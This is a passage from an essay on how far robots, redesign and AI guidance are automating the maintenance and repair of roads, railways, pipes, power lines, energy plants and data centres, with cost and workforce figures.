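Machines seem to take over inspection before repair, as Friedrich and colleagues found for maintenance robots in general. They also seem to take over repeated work along a uniform line before work on one-off faults. To test these patterns, the table splits each job into finding the fault, reaching it, repairing it and checking the repair, and shows how each step is usually done in 2026 where such machines are in use.

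| Work | Finding | Reaching | Repairing | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mending road cracks and potholes | cameras, then inspectors | crew drives and closes the lane | crew, sometimes with a machine | crew |
| Levelling railway track | measuring vehicles and inspectors | crew rides on the machine | machine with a crew | machine measures the track |
| Sealing gas-main joints | unnecessary, as every joint gets sealed | crew digs one hole, robot drives in | robot under remote control | operators watch by camera |
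| Fitting parts to live power lines | drones | crew parks a lift truck | robot with an operator | crew |
| Cleaning desert solar panels | unnecessary | robot lives on the row | robot alone | output data |
| Rebuilding lines after a storm | meters, drones and patrols | crew clears the road | crew | crew |

### Roads

More than three quarters of road cracks become potholes within three years, according to the Local Government Association's *Hertfordshire County Council*, an account of a robot trial in England. Sealing a crack is much cheaper than mending the pothole later. It also looks like an easy job for a machine, which only has to follow the crack and fill it.

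*Performance Evaluation of the UT Automated Road Maintenance Machine*, by Haas, Traver and colleagues, reported field trials of a crack sealer at five locations in Texas in 1997 and concluded that the machine could cut the crew from seven or eight workers to three or four. Despite the potential savings, the National Academies' *Automated Applications for Infrastructure Owner-Operator Fleets* (2024) described automated pavement maintenance as still in its infancy. California had tried a semi-automated patching machine after two workers died filling potholes, but dropped it because of safety and handling problems.

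The National Academies also surveyed American road agencies. Of about 30 that answered, 21 used some automation to collect data on their road surfaces and only three used any to repair them. A large part of cameras' advantage is that they can find faults during journeys made for other reasons. One system searches for potholes in video from more than 400,000 vehicles. West Sussex County Council's *New AI technology trial aims to make West Sussex road inspections safer* describes cameras on eight inspection vehicles that record defects, but inspectors still drive the routes and confirm what the software finds. Cheaper inspection will probably lead councils to find more potholes, which they will then need more people to fill.

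Pothole machines still need a driver and take five to eight minutes per hole. They start by cutting a square around the hole, which gives it a regular shape that a simple tool can clean and fill. This works because asphalt is cheap and the top few centimetres of a road seldom contain anything valuable. Cutting into a wall the same way could damage a gas pipe behind it.

Robots without a driver are slower and have done very little real work. *Automated Repair of Road Cracks Based on Mobile Robot Vision Control* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that seals cracks at five centimetres a second, or 180 metres an hour. Its average error on thin cracks is 5 millimetres, which is as wide as many of the cracks. In Hertfordshire, scans of local roads helped to raise another robot's accuracy at detecting potholes from 66% to 100%, but that robot had fixed only "a small number of cracks".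 In August 2026 a startup called Silly Surfacing showed road-repairing rovers in Pittsburgh (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Pothole-patching robots*, 2026).

Automating a road repair can save little time if a crew still has to set out traffic cones. If the crew spends 40 minutes closing and reopening a lane for an eight-minute repair, a machine that filled the hole instantly would save only a sixth of the total time. The University of Cambridge has built a system that inspects the road, cleans and fills cracks, and sets out its own cones, but the demonstration it described in August 2026 was in simulation.

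### Railways

Until the middle of the twentieth century, gangs with jacks, picks and shovels kept railway track level. Each gang looked after a few miles, lifting rails that had sunk and packing stones under the sleepers. A tamping machine now does this as it moves along the track. It measures the height of the rails, lifts them, pushes vibrating steel prongs into the stones on either side of a sleeper and packs the stones underneath it. A large machine treats more than a kilometre an hour with a crew of a few people.

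The largest American railways had about 780,000 employees and 207,000 miles of route in 1960. By 2020 they had about 120,000 employees and 92,000 miles, so the number of employees per mile had fallen from 3.8 to 1.3. The big gangs that maintained track by hand have undoubtedly gone, but the fall in employees per mile is only loose evidence for the effect of track machines. The figures include everyone from drivers to clerks, and the railways also gave up most of their passenger trains and cut crews on their remaining trains.

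Track machines have replaced gangs with a few operators, but after some seventy years they still need those operators, so the work is mechanised rather than automated. Track-machine operators, who score high on the index by Sartor and colleagues, may well be easier to replace than the gangs were, because mechanisation has already reduced the job to steering equipment along a fixed path.

Finding faults in track is also partly automated. The US Federal Railroad Administration has inspection vehicles that measure track without disrupting trains. But federal rules still require people to inspect track by eye, with other methods as an optional supplement, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Strategy Report on the State of Robotics in Transportation* (2026). A railway that buys the best measuring equipment therefore still has to pay inspectors.

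The wires above the track need more varied work. Since July 2024, West Japan Railway has used a large robot with two arms and a head, mounted on a truck that can drive on rails. It can reach 12 metres high and carry up to 40 kilograms, according to AFP's *Japan deploys humanoid robot for railway maintenance* (2024). An operator in a cockpit on the truck sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms by moving their own. The Government of Japan's *Robots Inspired by Disaster* (2026) lists the dangerous jobs involved, such as repainting the structures that hold up the wires and cutting back trees.

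The railway expects to need about 30% fewer workers, according to heise online's *Japan*. The robot does the climbing and lifting, while a person still finds the problem, decides what to do and controls every movement. Controlling the robot from a few metres below prevents falls and electric shocks, but someone still has to be on site.

### Pipes

Crews have sent cameras through sewers for decades, usually from one manhole to the next. Gas mains have no manholes, so crews have to dig down to the pipe to insert a camera, and this digging is most of the work of inspection. Current camera systems for gas mains can inspect only about 200 feet (60 metres) at a time, according to the Northeast Gas Association's *NGA Gas School Presentation Robotic Inspection* (2026), so inspecting 1,000 feet of pipe takes at least three holes.

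The best-documented repair robot on any network is CISBOT, which seals the joints of cast-iron gas mains from inside while the gas is flowing. Demaitre watched a crew use it in Boston for *Innovative robot services from ULC avoid breaking ground* (2016). The crew loaded the 100-pound robot into a launch tube, bolted the tube to the main and pumped in nitrogen to drive out oxygen. After a 15-minute pressure test, they lowered the robot into the pipe on its cable. Two operators in a truck drove it to each joint, drilled a hole and injected sealant. The sealant cures in about a day and can add 50 years to the pipe's life.

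The crew operating CISBOT, a robot that seals joints in gas pipes, had about six people, worked from seven in the morning until seven at night and aimed for four or five joints a day, or roughly 16 hours of human work per joint. Even so, ENR's *Joint Filling Robot Is Game Changer for Gas Utilities* reports that sealing joints by robot costs a quarter as much as sealing them by hand and a tenth as much as replacing the pipe, even though each unit, with its truck, cost about $1 million. The figures come from Greg Penza of ULC, which makes the robot, so they may be generous. The saving is plausible because a crew sealing by hand has to dig down to the joints, while CISBOT can cover up to 450 metres of pipe from one hole.

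The robots sealed 50,000 joints in gas mains in Britain and the United States over 14 years, covering 183 kilometres of main, according to The Construction Index's *Gas pipe robot reaches repairs landmark*. They seal every joint they come to, so they don't have to work out which ones are leaking. But each robot has to fit the pipe, and ULC Technologies (2024) announced as a separate development that the method now worked in mains 12, 14 and 48 inches wide. Adapting a robot like this to another size of main takes more engineering, and adapting it to the pipes in a house would take still more.

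Lining a pipe avoids most of the digging and requires little robotics. Workers soak a flexible tube in resin, pull or push it into the old pipe and inflate it, then harden the resin with hot water, steam or ultraviolet light. In sewers, they then send in a remote-controlled cutter to reopen the connections to houses. The method began in London in 1971 and reached the United States in the 1980s, according to Trenchlesspedia's *A Look at CIPP and Aging Drinking Water Infrastructure*.

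The sewer and water-main costs below come from Kaushal, Najafi and Serajiantehrani (2020), *Sanitary Sewer Construction Cost Comparison Between Trenchless CIPP Renewal and Open-Cut Replacement*, with units converted to metres. The gas figures come from the University of Colorado Boulder (CU Boulder, 2024), which tested several kinds of internal replacement pipe.

| Pipe | Lining, per metre | Digging up and replacing, per metre |
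|---|---|---|
| Sewer up to 30 cm wide | $250 | $590 |
| Sewer 30 to 76 cm wide | $400 | $1,100 |
| Sewer over 76 cm wide | $1,900 | $2,310 |
| Water main, 15 to 30 cm wide | $1,070 | $2,460 |
| Gas or other main in a city centre | under $620 | about $6,200 |

Much of the sewer data is more than ten years old, so the gaps between the columns are more reliable than the prices. The gap almost disappears for large sewers, because the cost of a liner rises steeply with its width. It is very large in city centres, where most of the cost of replacement is digging up and restoring the street. The Boulder researchers add that a liner that performs as a new pipe counts as an investment, so a utility can pay for it without using its maintenance budget.

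Bends are still a problem, and the Boulder team planned to study next whether liners and robots could get around them. Robots may also combine inspection with repair. Spice (2024), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, describes a three-year project there to build one that does both in gas pipes.

American water mains break more than 260,000 times a year, or 11.1 times per 100 miles, according to figures cited by MacDonald and Gagliardo (2025). At that rate, a particular 100-metre stretch of pipe would burst only about once in 145 years, so stationing a robot there to wait would be impractical. Microphones on the pipe can narrow down the position of a leak. A crew then closes the valves, digs past any cables and gas pipes in the trench, pumps out the hole, and clamps or replaces the broken section. The only machine that does much of this work is the excavator, which a human operates.

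### Power lines

In the Chinese province of Hunan, drones patrol every power line of 35 kilovolts or more, flying themselves along stored routes past each tower. Hunan Daily (2026) reports that they are more than five times as efficient as people on foot. This is about as complete as automated inspection gets anywhere. The province's workers still carry out about 90,000 jobs a year on lines that are kept live so that customers don't lose power.

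Robots have started to help with work on live power lines. China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026) describes one that, under a remote operator's control, stripped the insulation from a live wire and fitted a grounding ring, a metal contact to which workers can later clamp a safety cable. According to China Daily, the robot fits a set of rings in 25 minutes, compared with 60 by hand, and power companies in 26 Chinese provinces and cities have used the technology.

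Local grid companies are still announcing their first attempts at live-line work with robots. CRI's *First Use of Live-line Work Robots in High-Altitude Areas* (2026) covers a job at about 3,000 metres. State Grid Ningdong Power Supply Company's press release *State Grid Ningdong Power Pioneers Intelligent Live-Line Maintenance with Robot-Driven Bird Repellent* (2026) describes fitting bird repellents to two poles. Grounding rings and bird repellents are new parts of a standard shape, fitted to an undamaged wire at a planned time. Splicing a wire that has snapped and wrapped around a tree would be much stronger evidence that robots can do repairs.

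State Grid, which runs most of China's network, plans to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan, according to unnamed people quoted in Li's *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*. Yang, in the South China Morning Post, converts that to about $1 billion. The average price is 800,000 yuan a robot, nine times the list price of Astribot's T1 humanoid, which suggests that machines for high-voltage work won't soon be as cheap as humanoids like the T1. The plan covers inspection, live-line work, emergencies and logistics. If most of the robots are for inspection, the purchase will be weak evidence about whether repair can be automated.

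After an ice storm brought down much of Quebec's grid in 1998, the utility Hydro-Québec developed a small remote-controlled vehicle that rolls along a wire and knocks off the ice. Well over a decade ago, the utility's later LineScout robot could cross the fittings that block a wire, take pictures, tighten bolts and clamp broken strands on live lines, under an operator's control. But a crew had to put LineScout on the wire, and it had to climb over fittings that a drone can fly past, so a drone is usually better for inspection alone. Contractors in Canada and the United States also use a remote-controlled arm, LineMaster, to hold live wires out of the way while people replace the pole.

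Contact testing of insulators, the discs that hold a live wire away from its tower, is a task between visual inspection and repair. Technicians used to climb the tower and test each disc, which took more than an hour on a large tower. China Daily reported that a Chinese robot cuts that time nearly in half, but the company using it had only just begun trials on live lines at the time of the report.

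Trees cause many power line faults. Aircraft with laser scanners can measure the gap between branches and wires along a route, and utilities use the results to decide where to cut. On open ground, machines do the cutting too. A driver steers a long-armed saw along the edge of the trees, or a helicopter pilot flies past with a column of circular blades hanging below. In towns, where the same line runs over sheds and gardens, climbers and crews in lift trucks do most of the cutting. Automating this work could save a lot of money, because Pacific Gas and Electric, the Californian utility, has spent more than $1 billion a year on clearing vegetation, and the work recurs as branches grow back. The shortage of machines suited to gardens is therefore probably due more to the difficulty of the work than to a lack of demand.

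### Wind turbines and solar farms

Rain and grit wear away the front edge of a wind turbine's blades, which spoils their shape and reduces output. A drone can photograph the blades in well under an hour, and software marks the damage. A few companies, including Aerones in Latvia and Rope Robotics in Denmark, make robots that hang from ropes, sand the worn edge and spread a new coating. Technicians have to rig the ropes, and operators supervise from the ground. Structural cracks and lightning damage vary more, and people on ropes still do most of those repairs.

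Stopping an onshore wind turbine for maintenance costs relatively little. A 3-megawatt turbine that averages 35% of its maximum output produces about 25 megawatt-hours a day, worth $1,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour. A robot that finishes two days sooner therefore saves $2,000 in lost power, which wouldn't pay for much of a crew's visit. The case for robots is much stronger offshore, where a 12-megawatt turbine at 50% output and $80 per megawatt-hour loses about $11,500 a day and maintenance also requires a ship.

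Cleaning solar panels may be the maintenance task in energy plants that is closest to being economically automated. In dry regions, robots from firms such as Israel's Ecoppia travel along the rows at night with soft brushes and no water, then park at the end and recharge. Routine cleaning needs no visiting crew. Dirt reduced the output of the world's solar plants by at least 3 to 4% in 2018, according to an estimate in the journal *Joule*. If regular cleaning recovers 4% at a 100-megawatt desert plant that averages a quarter of its maximum output, it adds about 8,800 megawatt-hours a year, worth some $260,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour. In rainy countries the weather does most of the cleaning, so the same robots may never pay for themselves.

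People still replace cracked panels, failed electronics and cables that rodents have chewed. They also repair the cleaning robots.

### Exceptions to the pattern

Automation doesn't always start with inspection. Solar-cleaning robots brush every panel without checking whether it's dirty. Pipeline operators were pushing devices called pigs through pipes to scrape them clean long before anyone built a pig with instruments to look for cracks. CISBOT and the tamping machine also work on everything in their path.

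Automatic power restoration is an even older exception. When a branch brushes a line, a switch called a recloser cuts the current, waits a moment and turns it back on. If the branch has fallen clear, the power stays on and nobody has to find the cause. Reclosers can't repair anything, but utilities have used them to restore service since the 1940s, decades before drones.

Rules also require people to do some inspections that machines could largely do. In the US, an inspector must come within arm's length of certain steel bridge parts whose failure could bring down the bridge. The Department of Transportation calls this a barrier to using robots, and says that agencies may also be unable to use all the data robots collect. If the rules changed, machines could take over such inspections quite suddenly, even without progress in robotics.

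There are fewer exceptions among one-off repairs. The most interesting is a Lufthansa Technik robot, listed by the Department of Transportation, that scans a damaged patch of an aircraft's skin, cuts it out and fills the gap. Every patch of damage is different, but the robot is semi-autonomous, the aircraft stands in a hangar and engineers know exactly what the skin is made of. The robot also cuts away the irregular part instead of mending it, as with the square cut around the pothole.

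In these cases, machines took over repeated work before repairs of one-off faults much more consistently than they took over inspection before repair. Where a machine can do the same thing at every point without a diagnosis, repair may be automated before inspection or without it. If somebody has to work out what is wrong at each place and choose a remedy, cameras tend to arrive decades before machines that can do the repair.

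### Storm restoration

A storm removes almost every advantage that machines have when working on a network. One falling oak can break a pole, pull down three wires, smash a transformer and block the road that the repair truck needs. The next fault, 200 metres on, is different. Rebuilding such a line might score 11 on the six-feature checklist, the same as the corroded pipe in the hallway. It loses a point only because much of the work needs strength more than a fine touch.

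A wire on the ground may be live even when the line is switched off upstream, because a household generator with faulty wiring can feed power back into it. Crews test the wire and connect it to earth before they touch it. They cut away any fallen tree carefully, because it may be holding a bent pole or a stretched wire that will spring loose. Then they set a new pole, hang the transformer, pull the wires to the right tension and check each connection before anyone turns the power back on. They also have to make repairs in the right order, because fixing the wire to one house won't restore its power while the substation is out.

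Hurricane Helene, which struck the south-eastern United States in September 2024, cut power to more than five million customers. Electricity meters showed which homes had lost power. Automatic switches sent power around some damaged sections, and crews used drones and helicopters to survey lines they couldn't drive to. In the mountains of North Carolina, floods and landslides had carried away roads and the poles beside them. About 50,000 workers from some forty states and Canada did the rebuilding with chainsaws, diggers and lift trucks, and some customers waited weeks for power.

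Faster surveys can shorten a recovery like this by no more than the time the survey takes. Suppose a storm leaves 20,000 damaged places and each takes a crew of four half a day to repair. That is 40,000 worker-days, or eight days for 5,000 people. If crews can't start until a three-day survey is finished, the whole recovery takes 11 days. Drones that cut the survey to one day would reduce the total to nine. A machine that halved the repair time at each place would save four days, but no such machine is on sale.

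Robots that only did storm work would sit idle for months, like a repair fleet sized for a hard frost. Line workers avoid this by building and maintaining lines in their home states and travelling when a storm hits elsewhere. China's live-line robots may be a step towards robots that are useful for ordinary line work. If robots reached that point, they could be sent to storms in the same way, though someone would still have to clear the roads for them.

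## Redesigning equipment and buildings to need less human repair

A utility can avoid much of its storm repair work by burying its wires, where branches can't reach them. It then has much less need for a robot that can untangle a wire from a fallen tree. But redesign often makes the remaining repairs harder. When a buried cable fails, a crew has to find the fault underground and dig.

### Maintenance that has already gone

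A car of the 1950s had a dozen or more joints that a mechanic greased every thousand miles or so. Sealed joints ended that work. Sealed wheel bearings often last more than 100,000 miles, after which a mechanic replaces the whole unit. Battery-electric cars have no engine oil, spark plugs or timing belt. Argonne National Laboratory estimated in 2021 that maintaining one costs 6.1 cents a mile, against 10.1 cents for a petrol car. The saving is only 40% because electric cars still wear out tyres and suspension.

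Estimates for street lamps vary more. JCSD, a local services district, says sodium lamps need service or replacement every three to five years, while LEDs last more than 20. Efficiency Smart's *A Guide to LED Municipal* gives lifespans of 24,000 to 40,000 hours for sodium lamps and 60,000 to 100,000 hours for LEDs, only two and a half times as long. Los Angeles began installing LEDs in 2009, so even its oldest haven't reached 20 years.

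Los Angeles made such a change to its street lights, and repairs fell from 70,000 in 2008 to 46,300 in 2012, a drop of 34%, according to Architect Magazine's *Los Angeles*. The conversion was still under way in 2012, but the number of repairs does not appear to have fallen much since. City of Los Angeles' *L.A.’s Smart Lighting Network* puts it at over 45,000 a year.

Theft is a large part of the reason. In LAist's *With broken streetlight complaints on the rise in LA*, the head of the city's lighting bureau said that thieves taking copper wire and power cause 40% of the outages. LADWP's *Mayor Bass Launches Historic Street Light Initiative* (2026) states that a copper-theft repair can cost at least four times as much as standard maintenance. If theft repairs were 40% of the total and cost four times as much as the others, they would account for 73% of the repair bill. Theft isn't the only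 reason, though. LAist reports that maintenance calls doubled between July 2025 and January 2026, while the bureau said copper theft was falling.

The LEDs reduced the most predictable work, swapping a dead lamp for an identical one. Replacing stolen cable is much less predictable, since the crew has to find out what the thieves took and damaged. The city is now trying a second redesign, with up to 60,000 solar lamps that have no copper wire to steal. That would cover about a quarter of its lights.

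Reading utility meters is inspection rather than repair, but it has the clearest employment record. *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, a US government survey, counted 52,510 meter readers, and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* counted 40,630. Singulariki, a website that reproduces official job projections, gives 20,100 for 2024, which is 62% fewer than in 2002. Utilities reduced the need for meter readers without using robots, by fitting meters that send their readings by radio, at first to a passing van and later straight to the company.

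The same projection has the number falling only to 17,700 by 2034, a much slower decline. The reason may be that many of the remaining workers do more than read meters. UWUA's *HOW IT’S DONE* (2026), a trade-union profile of one of them, describes investigating unusually high bills, exchanging meters and tracing crossed connections in blocks of flats that put one household's power on another's account.

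### Arranging a data centre for robots

Redesign can also make a task simple enough for a robot, as growers did when they bred tomatoes for mechanical harvesting. The best current example is the data centre, which one company owns and can arrange as it likes.

*Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft's technicians repair a bad network link. They start by unplugging the transceiver, a small device that converts between electrical signals and light, and plugging it back in after a few seconds. This is surprisingly effective. If the fault returns, they clean the transceiver and the end of the optical fibre, because dirt is a common cause. After that they replace the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the equipment it plugs into. Moving one cable can disturb its neighbours, so a repair sometimes causes new faults.

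A large data centre may contain tens of transceiver designs. Manufacturers have standardised the latches and electrical contacts, but the end that a technician grips varies in shape, material and stiffness. People barely notice this variation, but it is a serious problem for a robot's gripper. Hong and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to reduce it. They doubt that humanoids suit most of this work and have built small specialised machines instead. One inspects the eight fibres in a cable in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and flags the cable for human help if it can't confirm that they are clean.

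The Japanese telecoms company SoftBank has gone further by removing the cables from its server rack. In SoftBank's *Inside Look* (2025), the project leader explains that a robot only has to push the server into place. Metal clips at the back connect to a power bar, and the data and cooling connectors join without anyone seeing or guiding them. A floating mount corrects small errors in position. The robot finds the right slot with QR codes and lasers, and the aisles are straight and clear. On the six-feature checklist, this design would remove most of the variety, difficult access and need for touch. As of December 2025, SoftBank had yet to test the rack in the data centre it was building in Hokkaido.

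Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has also removed the cables inside its newest server trays, which helps human technicians too. StorageReview reports that the previous tray took about 100 minutes to assemble and that the new design cuts assembly and servicing time by a factor of 18, to under six minutes. Nvidia advertises only threefold faster servicing. The threefold figure is safer for a maintenance forecast, because assembling a new tray doesn't include finding a fault.

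### What Meta's robots did in 2026

Meta is testing robots in data centres much more like today's. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which retells reporting by Wired, describes trials at sites in Iowa and Ohio.

| Robot | Task in the trial |
|---|---|
| Two two-armed robots from Watney Robotics | swapping network cables |
| A Kinova arm | switching servers off and on |
| ABB machines | taking parts out and pushing them back in |
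| A simple remote-controlled device | pressing the power button on a Mac Mini or similar computer |

The cable robots have been on trial since June 2025. They are slower than technicians and work under supervision, so the task is far from being economically automated. One Meta worker told Wired that a successful system could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. This is one person's estimate, and the system doesn't yet work well enough, but the estimate is consistent with Hong and colleagues' description of the work, much of which consists of a few repeated actions.

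Staff still supervise the robots and have to move some of Meta's machines between buildings by hand. The company's older inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a green warning light from a red one. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim Robotics, told Wired that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

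Meta has also acknowledged internally that robots can't handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Microsoft's *CRAFT* describes a laboratory robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch from the earlier GB200 generation, along with a chopstick-like tool that parts the cables around a port. The two accounts don't really conflict, because a demonstration on one switch is much easier than months of work in a live data centre. Nvidia's new trays have no cables inside, so some of this work may disappear before robots can do it reliably.

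The button-pressing device shows how automating a task competes with redesigning equipment so that the task isn't needed. Most servers contain a management chip that lets an operator restart them over the network, so nobody needs to press a button. A Mac Mini has no such chip, so a device that presses its button is still useful.

### Leaving broken parts where they are

Some repairs are unnecessary because the equipment can keep working without the failed part. Microsoft's *A fail-in-place approach for sustainable server operations* presents Hyrax, a system that switches off a faulty part, such as a memory module, and keeps the rest of the server in use. Microsoft studied failures across five generations of servers and found that Hyrax cut the demand for repairs by 60% without reducing the data centre's capacity. A technician might then visit a row of racks every few weeks and fix several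 servers at once.

Microsoft tried an extreme version with Natick, a sealed capsule of servers on the seabed. Less than 1% of the servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Explanations include the nitrogen inside the capsule and the absence of technicians knocking cables. Nobody could repair failed servers until the capsule came up, so losses might accumulate over a longer period.

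Fewer failures also make a repair robot harder to justify. If repairs fall by 60%, a robot needs two and a half times as many servers within reach to stay equally busy. Batching repairs also favours people, because one technician can cover many rows, while a robot fixed to one row sits idle between batches.

### How long old stock lasts

A company can change its servers quickly because it replaces them often, but houses and pipes are replaced much more slowly. If a fraction *r* of the remaining old stock is replaced each year, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ. At 1% a year, 74% remains after 30 years, and at 3%, 40% remains.

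Buildings and water pipes are mostly renovated or replaced at a rate of about 1% a year or less. England demolishes fewer than 10,000 of its roughly 25 million homes a year. The European Commission estimated in 2020 that about 1% of the EU's buildings get an energy renovation each year, and 0.2% get a deep one that cuts energy use by at least 60%. A Utah State University survey in 2018 found that water utilities replaced 0.8% of their mains a year.

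The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that large power transformers were about 40 years old on average. If each transformer is equally likely to be due for replacement in any year and the total number stays constant, the annual replacement rate is one divided by the average age, or about 2.5%. Microsoft keeps its servers for at least six years, so it replaces at most about a sixth of them each year.

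| Old stock | Share replaced or refitted each year | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| English homes, counting only demolition | under 0.04% | about 99% |
| EU buildings, deep energy renovation | 0.2% | 94% |
| Water mains | 0.8% | 79% |
| EU buildings, any energy renovation | 1% | 74% |
| Large US power transformers | 2.5% | 47% |
| Servers on a six-year cycle | 17% | under 1% |

The building figures are only a rough guide to repairs, because an owner can insulate a house without replacing its rusty pipes, or replace the pipes while renovating a bathroom without touching the insulation. The relevant measure is how often people replace the part that fails. Los Angeles converted 165,000 of its 215,000 street lights in about seven years because it put new heads on the old poles. The variety of lights still slowed the work. The City of Los Angeles had more than 400 styles and says that the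 later phase, which included the decorative ones, was more labour-intensive and finished only in 2018–19.

The number of repairs can also fall faster than old equipment is replaced. Suppose a fifth of a town's water mains cause half of its bursts. If the utility replaces 0.8% of its mains each year, starting with that fifth, it will halve the bursts in 25 years with 80% of the old pipe still in the ground. This assumes that the remaining pipes don't get worse with age, although iron pipes do. Lining the old pipes would be quicker than replacing them wherever it costs less than digging.

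Old buildings hold back robots in the same way. SoftBank can have straight aisles and QR codes because it is starting with a new building. In the 1930s house, somebody would have to open the wall to fit modern joints and an access panel. Opening the wall is most of the work of repairing a leak, so few owners will do it before the pipe leaks. The plumber who fixes the leak can also install a panel. If each house has such a leak once in thirty years, about 3% of houses would get a panel each year, but only at the stretch of pipe that leaked.

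### When replacement takes over from repair

People often object, with some justification, that sealed products only move the labour, because users throw away what they used to mend. Los Angeles replaced whole lamp heads rather than fitting LED modules inside the old ones, partly because a new head comes with a clean warranty. Microsoft notes that liquid cooling makes servers slower and more complicated to repair.

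Installing the new equipment also takes labour. Los Angeles converted about 23,000 lights a year, and in 2012 it made 23,700 fewer repairs than in 2008, so workers went up the poles about as often as before while the conversion lasted. Fitting 60,000 solar lamps in two years would take another 30,000 visits a year.

A new product reduces labour in the long run only if its lifespan increases by a larger factor than the work of replacing it. If an LED lasts five times as long as a sodium lamp and takes three times the labour to replace, the yearly work falls by 40%. If it lasts only two and a half times as long, which is Efficiency Smart's ratio, the yearly work rises by 20%. Buyers therefore have reason to be wary of sealed products that last only modestly longer.

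The objection gives less reason to think that people will keep the work. Replacing a standard unit takes much less diagnosis than repairing the old one, and the unit is made in a factory, where machines do more of the labour. Replacement is therefore easier to automate than repair, at least where a machine can reach the unit. But a boiler in a cramped cellar is still heavy, and somebody still has to connect it to old pipes.

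Growth can also cancel the savings. If the number of servers grows to two and a half times what it was, a 60% cut in repairs per server leaves total repairs unchanged. Meta says it needs more skilled workers and has started programmes to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year.

### Two numbers for the forecast

The hours that people spend on a maintenance task each year are

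*L* = *N* × *f* × *h* × (1 − *m*)

where *N* is the number of things in use, *f* the faults each one has in a year, *h* the human hours needed per fault, and *m* the share of that work machines do alone. Robots raise *m*. Redesign mostly lowers *f*, though it can raise *h*, and the stock-turnover rate limits how fast it can do either. In a data centre, redesign could change most of the work within two generations of servers, or about twelve years. For pipes behind the walls of existing houses, 30 years of replacement at 1% a year would remove only about a quarter of the repairs, unless owners replaced the worst pipes first.

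A forecast therefore needs both *L* and *m*, because *m* alone can be misleading. Suppose a town's workers spend 100 hours a week maintaining its street lights, 60 of them replacing dead lamps and 40 repairing damaged cables. The town could cut their work to 40 hours in two ways. If robots replace the lamps at a lower cost, machines do 60% of the work and street-light maintenance counts as economically automated. If the town instead installs lamps that almost never fail, people do all of the remaining work and the same task counts as not automated at all.

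## How AI guidance, wages and licensing affect the demand for human repairers

AI can reduce the human work in each repair without any robot, because a technician who can ask a computer what is wrong with a boiler may fix it in fewer hours. AI also changes who can do repairs and what they can charge. These effects matter to anyone selling repair robots, because the robots compete on price with human technicians.

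### The computer diagnoses and a person supplies the hands

Much of the plumber's work on the hallway leak was thinking, and a general-purpose AI model could do a lot of it. Before the visit, it could use the owner's photographs and meter readings to suggest the most likely fault and list parts for the van. It could suggest the next test at the house and draft the bill afterwards. The plumber would still cut the plaster and loosen the joint, the parts of the job that robots do worst.

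The effect of AI guidance on repairers' pay depends on how much they still need to know. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, imagine several tools for aircraft mechanics. One uses cameras and microphones on a hard hat to direct a worker with no special training. Airlines would have little reason to pay for a mechanic's expertise, so pay would fall even if they hired more people. Another tool advises a trained mechanic, who still makes the decisions and can take on harder faults. That should make the mechanic's skill more valuable, although it also lets beginners compete with veterans.

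A real tool from Schneider Electric is closer to the adviser. It compares an electrician's photographs with a database of past faults and suggests steps to try. Engineers who use it reportedly finish maintenance reports in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to raise wages, but had no data to check this.

AI advice can be useful long before a repair robot is, because technicians can ignore bad advice, though beginners are the least able to recognise it. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models gave convincing but wrong technical answers and struggled when a system had several faults at once. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) points out that a wrong action may damage an appliance and make it harder to repair, even if somebody later finds the right diagnosis.

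Contractors have so far used AI more in the office than in the field. In a 2025 survey by ServiceTitan, which sells them software, 59% used AI for administration and 39% in field operations, according to ACHR News. Google found that manual workers use AI with images and video at twice the average rate, according to PYMNTS's *Blue-Collar Workers Turn to AI, One Photo at a Time*. But Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that in most American occupations, fewer than half of workers use generative AI.

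### How much guidance helps

Most of the figures on guided technicians come from companies that sell guidance. The consultancy BCG supplied a large European rail operator with glasses that display procedures and connect technicians to remote experts. Within a month, experienced workers were 20% more efficient and newer ones nearly 30%. If "more efficient" means time saved, a job that took a veteran 120 minutes and a beginner 180 would now take 96 and about 126, which roughly halves the gap. BCG doesn't report the number of technicians or a comparison group, and the remote experts may account for some of the gain.

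Getting the repair right on the first visit can save more than working faster. The machine-tool maker Makino raised its first-visit repair rate from 35% to 84% in 18 months with software from Aquant, according to Business Reporter. If every visit had the same chance of success, the average repair fell from 2.9 visits to 1.2. Makino started from a very low rate and changed its whole service model at the same time, so other firms shouldn't expect as large an improvement.

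Aquant's own 2025 benchmark has by far the largest sample, with over 600,000 technician service records from nearly 160 organisations. 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment technicians, reports that organisations with AI tools resolved faults 39% faster, though those organisations may already have been better run.

The best-designed research on AI assistance is about office work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) covers randomised trials of generative AI with workers such as consultants, web developers and customer service agents. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer support agents and found a productivity gain of about 15%, mostly among novices. A novice plumber might gain less, since good advice doesn't teach someone to feel when a thread is giving way.

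Experienced workers may gain more from AI in the trades than in offices. In Krane's interview *Christopher Stanton on What 'Reshaped, Not Replaced' Really Means for the Trades*, Stanton says a technician with twenty years' experience may spend much of the day ordering parts and doing paperwork. If AI takes over those tasks, the technician's employer gets more hours of its scarcest skill. Stanton is a Harvard labour economist who advises an AI firm for heating and cooling technicians.

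It seems reasonable to guess that AI guidance will save technicians 10 to 20% of their time over the next few years. Most of the larger published figures come from success stories that vendors selected.

### Guidance delays robots and also helps to train them

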